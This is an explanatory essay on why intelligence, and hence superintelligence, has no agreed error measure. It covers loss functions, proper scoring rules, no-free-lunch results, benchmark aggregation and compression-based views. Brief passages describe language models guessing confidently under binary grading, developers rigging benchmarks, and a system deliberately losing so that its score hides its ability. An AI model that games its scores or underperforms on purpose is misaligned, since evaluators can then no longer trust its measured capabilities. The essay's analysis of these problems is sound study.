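# Defining superintelligence: why intelligence has no error measure like those of regression and classification

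## What does an error measure do in regression and classification?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical computer system that greatly exceeds people across virtually all cognitive domains. Writers dispute the exact wording, but this definition is close to philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which appears in *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. General intelligence, which both terms presuppose, is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.

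Saying that one system "exceeds" another compares two amounts, so it is natural to want a number for each. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, already have such numbers for narrower abilities. They can measure how far a model's predicted house prices are from the real ones, or how often a program that sorts X-rays gets the diagnosis wrong. These measures rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook because they usually hold in ordinary prediction problems.

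### Four loss functions

Regression means predicting a quantity, such as the price of a house from its size and location. Classification means predicting a label from a finite list, such as "spam" or "not spam". In both, a programmer supplies examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), illustrates classification with a detector, where the input is the energy that a particle leaves in an array of sensors and the label is "electron" or "proton".

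A loss function is a rule that turns each wrong answer into a number, the cost of the miss. Write y for the true answer and f for the model's answer. Four loss functions cover most everyday work:

- Squared error, for quantities: (y − f)².
- Absolute error, also for quantities: |y − f|.
- Zero-one loss, for labels: 0 if f = y, and 1 otherwise. Its average over many cases is the rate of wrong labels.
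- Log loss, for models that output probabilities: −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what in fact happened.

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.22. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and infinite at 0.

Much depends on the rule. For example, two models try to predict three true values, 10, 20 and 30.

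| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction where the truth is 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Prediction where the truth is 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Prediction where the truth is 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Mean squared error | 5.7 | 12 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.3 | 2 |

A misses by 2, 2 and 3. B is right twice and misses once by 6. A has the lower squared error, because squaring makes one miss of 6 count as much as nine misses of 2. B has the lower absolute error, since a miss of 6 then counts only as much as three misses of 2. An engineer who can tolerate small errors but not a large one has reason to choose A, and a trader who loses a fixed sum for every unit of error has reason to choose B. Duarte and colleagues count squared error's sensitivity to outliers as a drawback and mention compromises such as the Huber loss.

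The best prediction also depends on which of the two rules is used, even for someone who knows the exact probabilities. Suppose a quantity is 0 nine times in ten and 100 the tenth time, so its mean is 10 and its median is 0. Always predicting 10 gives an average squared error of 900, against 1,000 for always predicting 0. The average absolute errors are 18 and 10, so predicting 0 is better by that measure. In general, the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error.

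*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster looks best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The statistician knew the process generating the values and always predicted the true mean for that day. The optimist always predicted 5, and the pessimist always predicted 0.05. On squared error, the statistician won with 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. On relative error (the absolute error divided by the forecast), the optimist won. Gneiting recommends either announcing the loss function beforehand or telling forecasters which summary to report, such as the mean. When a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge tailored each prediction to the announced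 loss function, that forecaster matched or beat the other three under every one.

### What has to be in place first

Scores like these work because they have a fixed population of cases, a known right answer for each case, a rule for how much each error counts, and a best possible value.

The population is the test distribution: the cases from which the examples used for scoring come, each with its own frequency. If x is the input and L the loss function, a model's true score is its expected loss over that population, which statisticians call the risk:

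R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

Researchers usually cannot examine the whole population, so they average the loss over a sample of n cases. This test sample must exclude the training examples, since a model could memorise those. Duarte and colleagues add that researchers should never use the test sample to make decisions about the model, and should keep a separate sample for that purpose.

An error rate measured on one population may not hold for another. Physicists often train and test classifiers on simulated particles, and because the simulation is never perfect, the error rate may be different in the real detector. They also tend to train on equal numbers of signal and background events, while in real data the signal may be very rare or may not exist. The model's probabilities are then wrong for the real data, but physicists can correct them with Bayes' theorem if they know the frequencies of signal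 and background in both the training data and the real data.

The lowest possible error is zero when the inputs determine the answer, but often they do not. For a fair coin, no model can achieve an average log loss below 0.69. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of y for the given x, and the remaining error comes from the spread of the actual values around that average. The exact minimum is seldom known in practice, but it is never below zero, so a model with an error of 0.1 can improve by at most 0.1.

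### When one kind of case is rare

If one person in a hundred has a disease, a "test" that calls everybody healthy is wrong only 1% of the time. A real test, tried on 10,000 people, might find 90 of the 100 who are ill and raise a false alarm for 198 of the 9,900 who are well. It would make 208 mistakes, an error rate of 2.1%, so by the rate of wrong labels it would be about twice as bad as calling everybody healthy.

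The problem is that the zero-one loss counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally. If a missed illness counts 50 times as much, the empty test has a total loss of 5,000 and the real one 698. The real test has the lower loss whenever a missed illness counts more than 2.2 times as much as a false alarm. Doctors may disagree about the right ratio, but two doctors who agree on it and use the same patient records will get the same ranking, whatever they think of the tests.

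In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes had occurred on 51 of the occasions, and Finley had forecast 28 of them and raised 72 false alarms.

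Three critics then offered better scores and got three different numbers for the same forecasts. Gilbert subtracted the hits that a forecaster could expect by luck, and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he had raised an alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142. On Gilbert's and Peirce's scales, the constant forecast of "no tornado" earns zero, as it should. The critics also disagreed about whether the method could handle more than two kinds of event. Peirce believed he could extend his score to do so, while Doolittle thought that "no single numerical expression" could properly do it.

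### Scores that make honesty pay

Finley's forecasts were simply yes or no. Forecasts given as probabilities need a scoring rule, which is a loss function for probabilities, and a poorly chosen rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and she announces some probability q. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If her penalty is the distance |q − y|, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which equals 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she minimizes it by announcing q = 1, which claims that rain is certain.

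The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, is the squared distance (q − y)² between the announced probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she announces 70%, 0.25 if she announces 90%, and 0.30 if she announces 100%. Expected log loss is also lowest at q = 0.7. It is 0.61 for 70%, 0.76 for 90%, and infinite for 100%.

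Rules with this property are proper scoring rules. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for announcing the probabilities P when the forecaster believes Q, and a rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if only the honest announcement reaches the minimum. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper.

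Log loss depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while the Brier score for several outcomes also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. Suppose the possible outcomes are dry, rain and snow, and the day turns out dry. One forecaster gave these outcomes 50%, 25% and 25%, and another gave them 50%, 50% and 0%. Both have a log loss of 0.69. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) defines the Brier score as {1 − q(x)}², where q(x) is the probability given to the actual outcome x, plus the squares of the probabilities given to the other outcomes. This comes to 0.375 for the first forecaster and 0.5 for the second. With more than two outcomes, log loss is essentially the only proper rule that ignores how the remaining probability is spread. With just two, all of the remaining probability goes to the other outcome, so this difference between the rules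 disappears.

Propriety guarantees that a perfect forecaster comes first, but different proper rules can rank imperfect ones differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives a case in which one forecast is too spread out, another is too narrow, and the better score goes to one or the other depending on the rule. The rare disease gives a simpler example. Suppose each patient's chance of illness is 1%, but one doctor tells every patient it is zero and another tells every patient it is 20%. The first doctor has the better Brier score, 0.010 against 0.046, but the first doctor's log loss becomes infinite as soon as one patient is sick. Du recommends always including log loss among the scores, partly because it can be interpreted directly in bits of information. Waghmare and Ziegel say only that the rule must suit the application.

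These details matter for AI because researchers mostly compare systems through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks of predictive skill as the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models. Many benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that under such a rule a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while someone who admits ignorance has none. Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading helps confident falsehoods persist in language models, and they prefer changing the scoring of the main benchmarks to adding new tests for falsehood. If a wrong answer lost a full point, guessing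 would raise a model's expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

### From predictions to actions

Much of what people call intelligence involves acting, and there is rarely a list of correct actions to compare an agent's actions with. An agent is a system that acts, the environment is the world it acts in, and the reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate these terms with a game. A player guesses whether tossing two 50-cent coins will give 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

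Reward can take the place of a right answer, but someone has to decide before scoring starts how much later rewards count, because that can determine which agent is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with another that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

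Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. Arthur Jensen called it a general factor that runs through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi denied that it was a single ability. Legg and Hutter found enough common ground to offer their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also conceded that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one.

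## Why can general intelligence not be scored the same way?

Legg and Hutter's definition refers to goals and environments but doesn't list any, so nobody can compute a score from it as it stands. CeSIA makes this complaint about their definition and about OpenAI's definition of AGI as "systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". These definitions leave open which humans, goals and work count, and those details are hard to fill in. A disease test has a population of patients, a correct diagnosis for each one, a penalty for each kind of mistake and a best possible score, but general intelligence has no agreed version of any of these.

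### Which tasks count?

A hospital can test a diagnostic program on its own patients, since they are the people the program is meant to diagnose. It is much less clear what to test a generally intelligent system on. CeSIA proposes describing a system by the percentage of skilled adults it outperforms and the percentage of cognitive tasks on which it does so. Chess engines, for example, outperform everyone on roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks. But that figure depends on how the tasks are divided. Translation could count as one task or as thousands, one for each pair of languages. Splitting it up makes a translation program look more general, though the program can't do anything new.

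Giving every possible task equal weight seems neutral, but it makes all learners tie, as the physicist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s in what became the "no free lunch" theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether her oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories, from three tasty bowls to three bad ones. If she always guesses "tasty", she is right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three, and never in one, so her average error is one half. If she guesses instead that each bowl will be like the last, she does well in different histories, but the counts are the same. No rule for guessing can do better, because whatever she has tasted so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of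 the remaining histories and bad in the other half.

The same counting works for larger problems. Suppose a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what the learner has seen. For any unseen input, each possible output is correct in k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or one in k. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs. The learner sees that the inputs 4, 8 and 11 produce the outputs 4, 8 and 11, and has to guess the output for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct in about 15 quintillion of them. Most people would guess 0, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits the observations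 and gives 9.

Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by setting some data aside, training each algorithm on the rest, and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on the data set aside. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the one that makes the most errors would work equally well on new cases. By a companion theorem, a program that looks for the lowest point in a landscape by walking downhill does no better, averaged over all landscapes, than one that walks uphill.

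Nobody takes this as practical advice. Wolpert stresses that he isn't claiming all problems are equally likely, and that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it is used on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that weighting all problems equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because however many bowls of oatmeal someone has eaten, a prediction about the next one would still have only a fifty-fifty chance of being right.

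The real world has much more order than that. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer. For a random string of bits, the chance that some program at least ten bits shorter can produce it is at most 1 in 512. Real data sets, by contrast, are highly compressible. They also rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and used these to train neural networks designed for photographs. They proved that the networks generalised well to new cases, even though the tables had no spatial structure. They conclude that a single learner biased towards simple patterns can handle many unrelated problems.

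Wolpert replies that it is not enough to say the world favours some problems over others, because as many ways of favouring problems help one algorithm as help its rival. Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience can't settle which way is right either, because predicting the next problem from past ones is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert needs to justify weighting everything equally and has not done so. They accept the weaker result that every learner relying on data alone fails in some situation where another learner succeeds.

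Measuring intelligence does not require settling this dispute about whether anyone can justify a learning algorithm. If all tasks have equal weight, every learner gets the same score, so a useful score needs unequal weights, and somebody has to choose them. Universal intelligence, the measure Legg and Hutter propose, gives more weight to simpler environments.

The theorem does not rule out a machine that outperforms people at everything people care about. Such a machine would do no better than people in a world without patterns, but the real world has patterns. The theorem also does not determine what engineers should build. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) uses it to defend specialised models against general-purpose ones, but also notes that the theorem does not specify which designs have which drawbacks.

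### Prediction and steering

Even if everyone agreed on a list of tasks, many of the tasks would have no answer key. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering includes planning, decision-making, design and anything else that helps bring about one outcome instead of another. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that only prediction has an objective score.

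Predictions can be scored because there is only one reality to check them against. Yudkowsky and Soares favour log loss, a proper scoring rule that gives the same total however someone divides up a question. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a blue sky, and a 50% chance that the ground will be dry if the sky is blue. If the day turns out blue and dry, her loss is 0.223 for the sky and 0.693 for the ground. If she instead treats "blue and dry" as a single outcome with a probability of 40%, her loss is the same total, 0.916. Log loss doesn't determine which questions to ask, so the problem of choosing tasks remains. But once someone has chosen the questions, anyone can score the answers, and good forecasters with the same information will tend to agree.

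Agents that steer well can aim for different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. If Alice wants pepperoni pizza and Bob wants pineapple, and both end up with pineapple, Bob has steered well and Alice has steered badly. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which gives a number for how much it wants each outcome. A tester can check the probabilities against events, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, there is no correct utility function to compare the agent's with.

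One objection is that people often score steering. The chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate, and its results against other players measure how well it does so. In Legg and Hutter's coin game, the player's winnings are the score. A researcher can give a robot a point for every block it stacks. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some steering skills are useful whatever the goal, just as driving lessons are useful wherever the driver wants to go. A tester could therefore assign a system many different goals and count how often it reaches them.

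Running a school can't be scored like chess, because no rules define success the way the rules of chess define winning. A head teacher might raise exam results while making her pupils miserable, and parents may disagree about whether she has succeeded. Even if they agree, the most important effects may take decades to appear, and nobody can see what would have happened if she had acted differently.

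The tester also needs the system to pursue the assigned goal. If a chess program loses to a child, it may be weak or it may be trying to let the child win, and the score is the same in both cases. Even a tester who assigns a thousand goals has to choose them and decide how much each one counts.

Another option is to ask people which results they prefer. LMArena, a website where users compare answers from different language models, uses their choices to estimate one quality score for each model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that users want different things from a model, such as conciseness or warmth, and uses voting theory to give large groups with shared tastes a fair say in the ranking. This may help people find a model they like, but it doesn't show which group has the right taste.

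### Combining scores for different abilities

Suppose researchers have agreed on two tasks, mathematics and negotiation, and on how to score each out of 100. System A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in negotiation. System B scores 55 in both.

| Way of combining the scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60 | 55 |
| Geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) | 52 | 55 |
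| Average with negotiation counted twice | 50 | 55 |

A is ahead on the plain average, and B is ahead on the other two. On a weighted average, A leads if negotiation has less than 7/12 of the total weight. The doctors who compared disease tests also needed a weight, but they could get one by asking how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. For intelligence in general, it is hard to see how anyone would work out how much worse a failed negotiation is than a failed proof. A mathematician has reason to prefer A and a diplomat has reason to prefer B, even if they agree about what each system can do. CeSIA's two percentages raise the same difficulty. CeSIA compares a system with 90% performance on 30% of tasks to one with 60% performance on 70% of tasks and says that they might need different safety protocols, but it gives no rule for deciding which is more capable overall.

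The ranking also depends on the marking scale. If the mathematics examiner marks out of 50 instead of 100, A's total becomes 75 and B's becomes 82.5, so B ranks higher although neither has changed an answer.

One way to avoid this is to ignore the sizes of the scores and use only the order of the systems on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat such a benchmark as an election, in which the tasks are voters and the AI models are candidates. They then apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

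- No single task always decides the overall order.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, and not on which other models take part.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Many benchmarks rank models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Zhang and Hardt show that this method breaks the condition about other models. In their example, three models, here called X, Y and Z, compete on nine tasks, and then a fourth, W, joins them. Each ranking runs from best to worst.

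| Number of tasks | Ranking without W | Ranking with W |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Without W, X and Y tie with ten wins each. Adding W puts Y ahead of X, although neither has changed, because Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six. Deciding each pair by the majority of tasks would prevent this, but here it produces a cycle, since X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five.

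Arrow's theorem doesn't show how serious such problems are in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured them in 18 real benchmarks. For the seven that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but shouldn't change their order. For the eleven that use win rates, they added weaker models. The more the rankings of models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more these irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for win rates. On GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, the changes could reverse the order of 11% of pairs of models. On OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science, they could reverse 54%. These are close to worst cases, because a computer searched for the most disruptive changes and could randomise nearly all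 the answers on some tasks. But even when at least half of the answers on every task stayed intact, it could reverse 13% of pairs on OpenLLM. A test of general intelligence needs very different tasks, and Zhang and Hardt found rankings least stable under those conditions.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real combinations may be more orderly, and recent work partly supports this. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied older language models on MMLU, a benchmark with questions in 57 subjects. When it compared models on accuracy and efficiency together, it found majority circles in 51 of the subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. Majority voting always gave a consistent ranking when all three measures were of accuracy, but did so in 81% of cases when one was of accuracy and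 two were of efficiency. Consistent rankings are thus easiest to get when all the measures capture nearly the same thing, and whether measures of mathematics and negotiation do so is an empirical question.

The method of combining scores also affects how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many MMLU subjects a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. The median model would need 16 of the 57 subjects if the leaderboard used the plain average, and 44.5 if it used mean win rate. So mean win rate is harder to cheat, but unlike the plain average, it lets a new model change the order of two others.

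### No perfect score to aim for

A benchmark has a maximum score, just as an error rate has a minimum, but its questions may be too easy to show whether a system with full marks could still improve. Nobody has worked out the best possible way to play chess, for example, so nobody knows how far the strongest programs are from it.

Theorists do have an ideal for prediction, called Solomonoff induction after its inventor, Ray Solomonoff. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and combines their predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues describe it as the formal optimum for a predictor with unlimited computing power. It can compete with every learner that a computer can run, although it may do much worse than a specialist that starts with relevant background knowledge. But no computer can run it, because no program can determine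 in general whether other programs will ever finish.

There is also no best learner among those that a computer can run. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about learners that predict endless sequences of zeros and ones. Belot proved that, by several standards of success, every computable learner can be improved on by another computable learner, which succeeds in all the same situations and in others too. That learner can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. Because there is no best learner, a tester could show that one of these learners is better than another but could not measure how far either is from the best.

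## Is prediction error itself a measure of intelligence?

Some researchers believe that predicting text already measures intelligence, because it draws on every ability that people write about. Each prediction can be checked against the next word in the text. The score, called log loss, is measured in bits and can't fall below zero. Suppose a page contains the line "34 × 182 = 6,188". A reader who can multiply predicts the four digits of the answer with near certainty, so her log loss on them is close to zero. A reader who gives each digit a probability of one in ten has a total log loss of 13.3 bits. Ignorance of medicine or law increases log loss in the same way on text about those subjects.

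### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, which means storing it in fewer bits without losing anything. Take the message AAAABBCD. With four possible letters, a plain code needs two bits for each, or 16 bits in all. A model that expects some letters more than others can give the likelier ones shorter codes:

| Letter | Probability p | Code | Length in bits, −log₂ p |
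|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The message now takes 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 + 3 = 14 bits, which is also the model's total log loss on the message in base 2. A model that gives every letter a probability of one quarter has a total loss of 16 bits, so it doesn't shorten the message.

A method called arithmetic coding can compress text using any set of predicted probabilities. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first letter, with each slice as wide as that letter's probability. It then divides the actual first letter's slice among the possible second letters in the same way, and so on. The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual letters, and naming a number inside it takes about −log₂ of that width in bits. A receiver with the same model can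 repeat the divisions to recover the text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, therefore treat learning to predict language and learning to compress it as equivalent.

The receiver needs a copy of the model to decompress the text, so the compressed size should include the model too. Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006 for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, and its rules count the decompression program as part of the result. Huang and colleagues leave the model out because its size becomes negligible when it compresses enough text. It would have been far from negligible in their tests, where the largest sample of text had 131 million characters. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

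### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction shows what prediction could achieve with unlimited computing power. Imagine writing a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. Solomonoff's probability for a string of data x is the total chance of all the programs whose output begins with x:

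M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Suppose the data so far are 010101, and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01 three times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next digit is 1 instead, only the longer program still fits, so later predictions come from it.

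This predictor can learn any pattern that a computer can produce. Suppose a program of k bits computes the true probabilities of the data, μ(x). That program alone contributes about 2^(−k) × μ(x) to the total, so M(x) is at least that large. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + k

up to a small constant. The left side is the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the true process from the start. The difference never exceeds about k bits, however long the data run. With k = 1,000, the average cost of not knowing the process is at most a thousandth of a bit over a million predictions.

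This is the best theoretical argument for the compression view. Finding the pattern in unfamiliar data is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and the predictor uses a single rule to find any computable pattern. But no computer can run the predictor, so we can't use it to find out whether real systems that predict better are also more capable.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues tested this on 31 publicly available language models, using 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. To match these three areas, they collected web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. The text dated from mid to late 2023, so the models were less likely to have been trained on it. They then measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress the text. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93,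 and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

The link became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. The choice of text therefore determines which abilities count. Cheating is still harder than on a fixed benchmark, because fresh text is easy to collect and about 3 million characters were enough for a stable result in the test of knowledge. Huang and colleagues left three models out of the mathematics comparison because the models appeared to have seen benchmark questions in training, and all three scored above the line fitted to the other models.

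More data and computing power could improve both a model's predictions and its other abilities. A strong correlation between the two among models built in much the same way therefore doesn't show that better prediction causes the other abilities.

Later work on code did not find a straight-line relationship between compression and coding ability. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer coding models in several programming languages and asked them to explain and repair code as well as write it. Some models knew how to program but gave answers in an unusable format, so the team first gave every model a little extra training on about 5,000 examples. For one model, this cut the number of empty answers on a benchmark from 136 to 1.

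Xuyang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. On such a curve, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. If one reduction raises a score from 20 to 30, the next raises it from 30 to 45. This can't continue forever, because scores stop at 100. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered a stretch of the curve that looks straight. In both studies, better compressors tended to score higher, but the studies differ on how much ability a given reduction represents.

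### Predicting planets without gravity

A model's benchmark scores may rise as its predictions improve, even if it has not understood what it predicts. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a neural network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its R² (the share of variation its predictions account for) was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that always predicts no movement.

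In their main test, the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues examined how the model generalises from a few examples. Under Newton's laws, the future motion of the bodies depends only on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which they call the state. They made 100 small data sets, each containing 100 examples of some simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. A model that used the state would make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But the copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

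Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force on a planet, and had a computer search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases, the same search on its predictions recovered the correct law all five times.

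The force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true force at two moments in each test orbit. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the model only had to work out how the force varies with distance. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was wrong too.

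Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Models trained on records of games almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Log loss does not directly reward a model for distinguishing two situations if the same things can happen next in both.

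Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, blaming the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead represented positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use, and checked how accurately they could read the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the model's internal activity.

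| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse | Error in predicting orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

A standard network can represent gravitational force if it is given only two positions. With a hundred, it fits an ellipse instead, as Kepler did. If these readings of the networks are a fair guide, choosing the model with the lowest prediction error gives the wrong one to anyone looking for the law of gravity, though a network doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from it. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. They expect the network that represents forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation.

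A defender of prediction error can object to the choice of test cases. If the tests included comets that pass close to Jupiter, or spacecraft firing their engines, fitting ellipses would fail and a model that used Newton's laws would have the lower loss. The defender could also count the size of the model, as the Hutter Prize does. A simulator based on Newton's laws needs only a short program, while the network of Vafa and colleagues has 109 million parameters. Both replies are reasonable, but the first requires someone to decide which unfamiliar cases to include, which is again the problem of choosing tasks. The second changes the measure, since the loss that developers normally report doesn't include model size.

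### Imitating the authors

Unlike a model of planetary motion, a model that predicts human text has to predict the mistakes people make. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a forum post, gives the example of a model trained on every recorded chess game. To predict the next move, it has to learn how weak players play as well as how strong ones do.

Suppose that in some position 30% of players find the winning move and 70% make the same blunder. A model that predicts these percentages has an average log loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), the lowest possible. A model that gives 99% to the winning move and 1% to the blunder has an average loss of 3.2. If each model chooses its moves according to these probabilities, the second wins far more often, though its loss is about five times as high.

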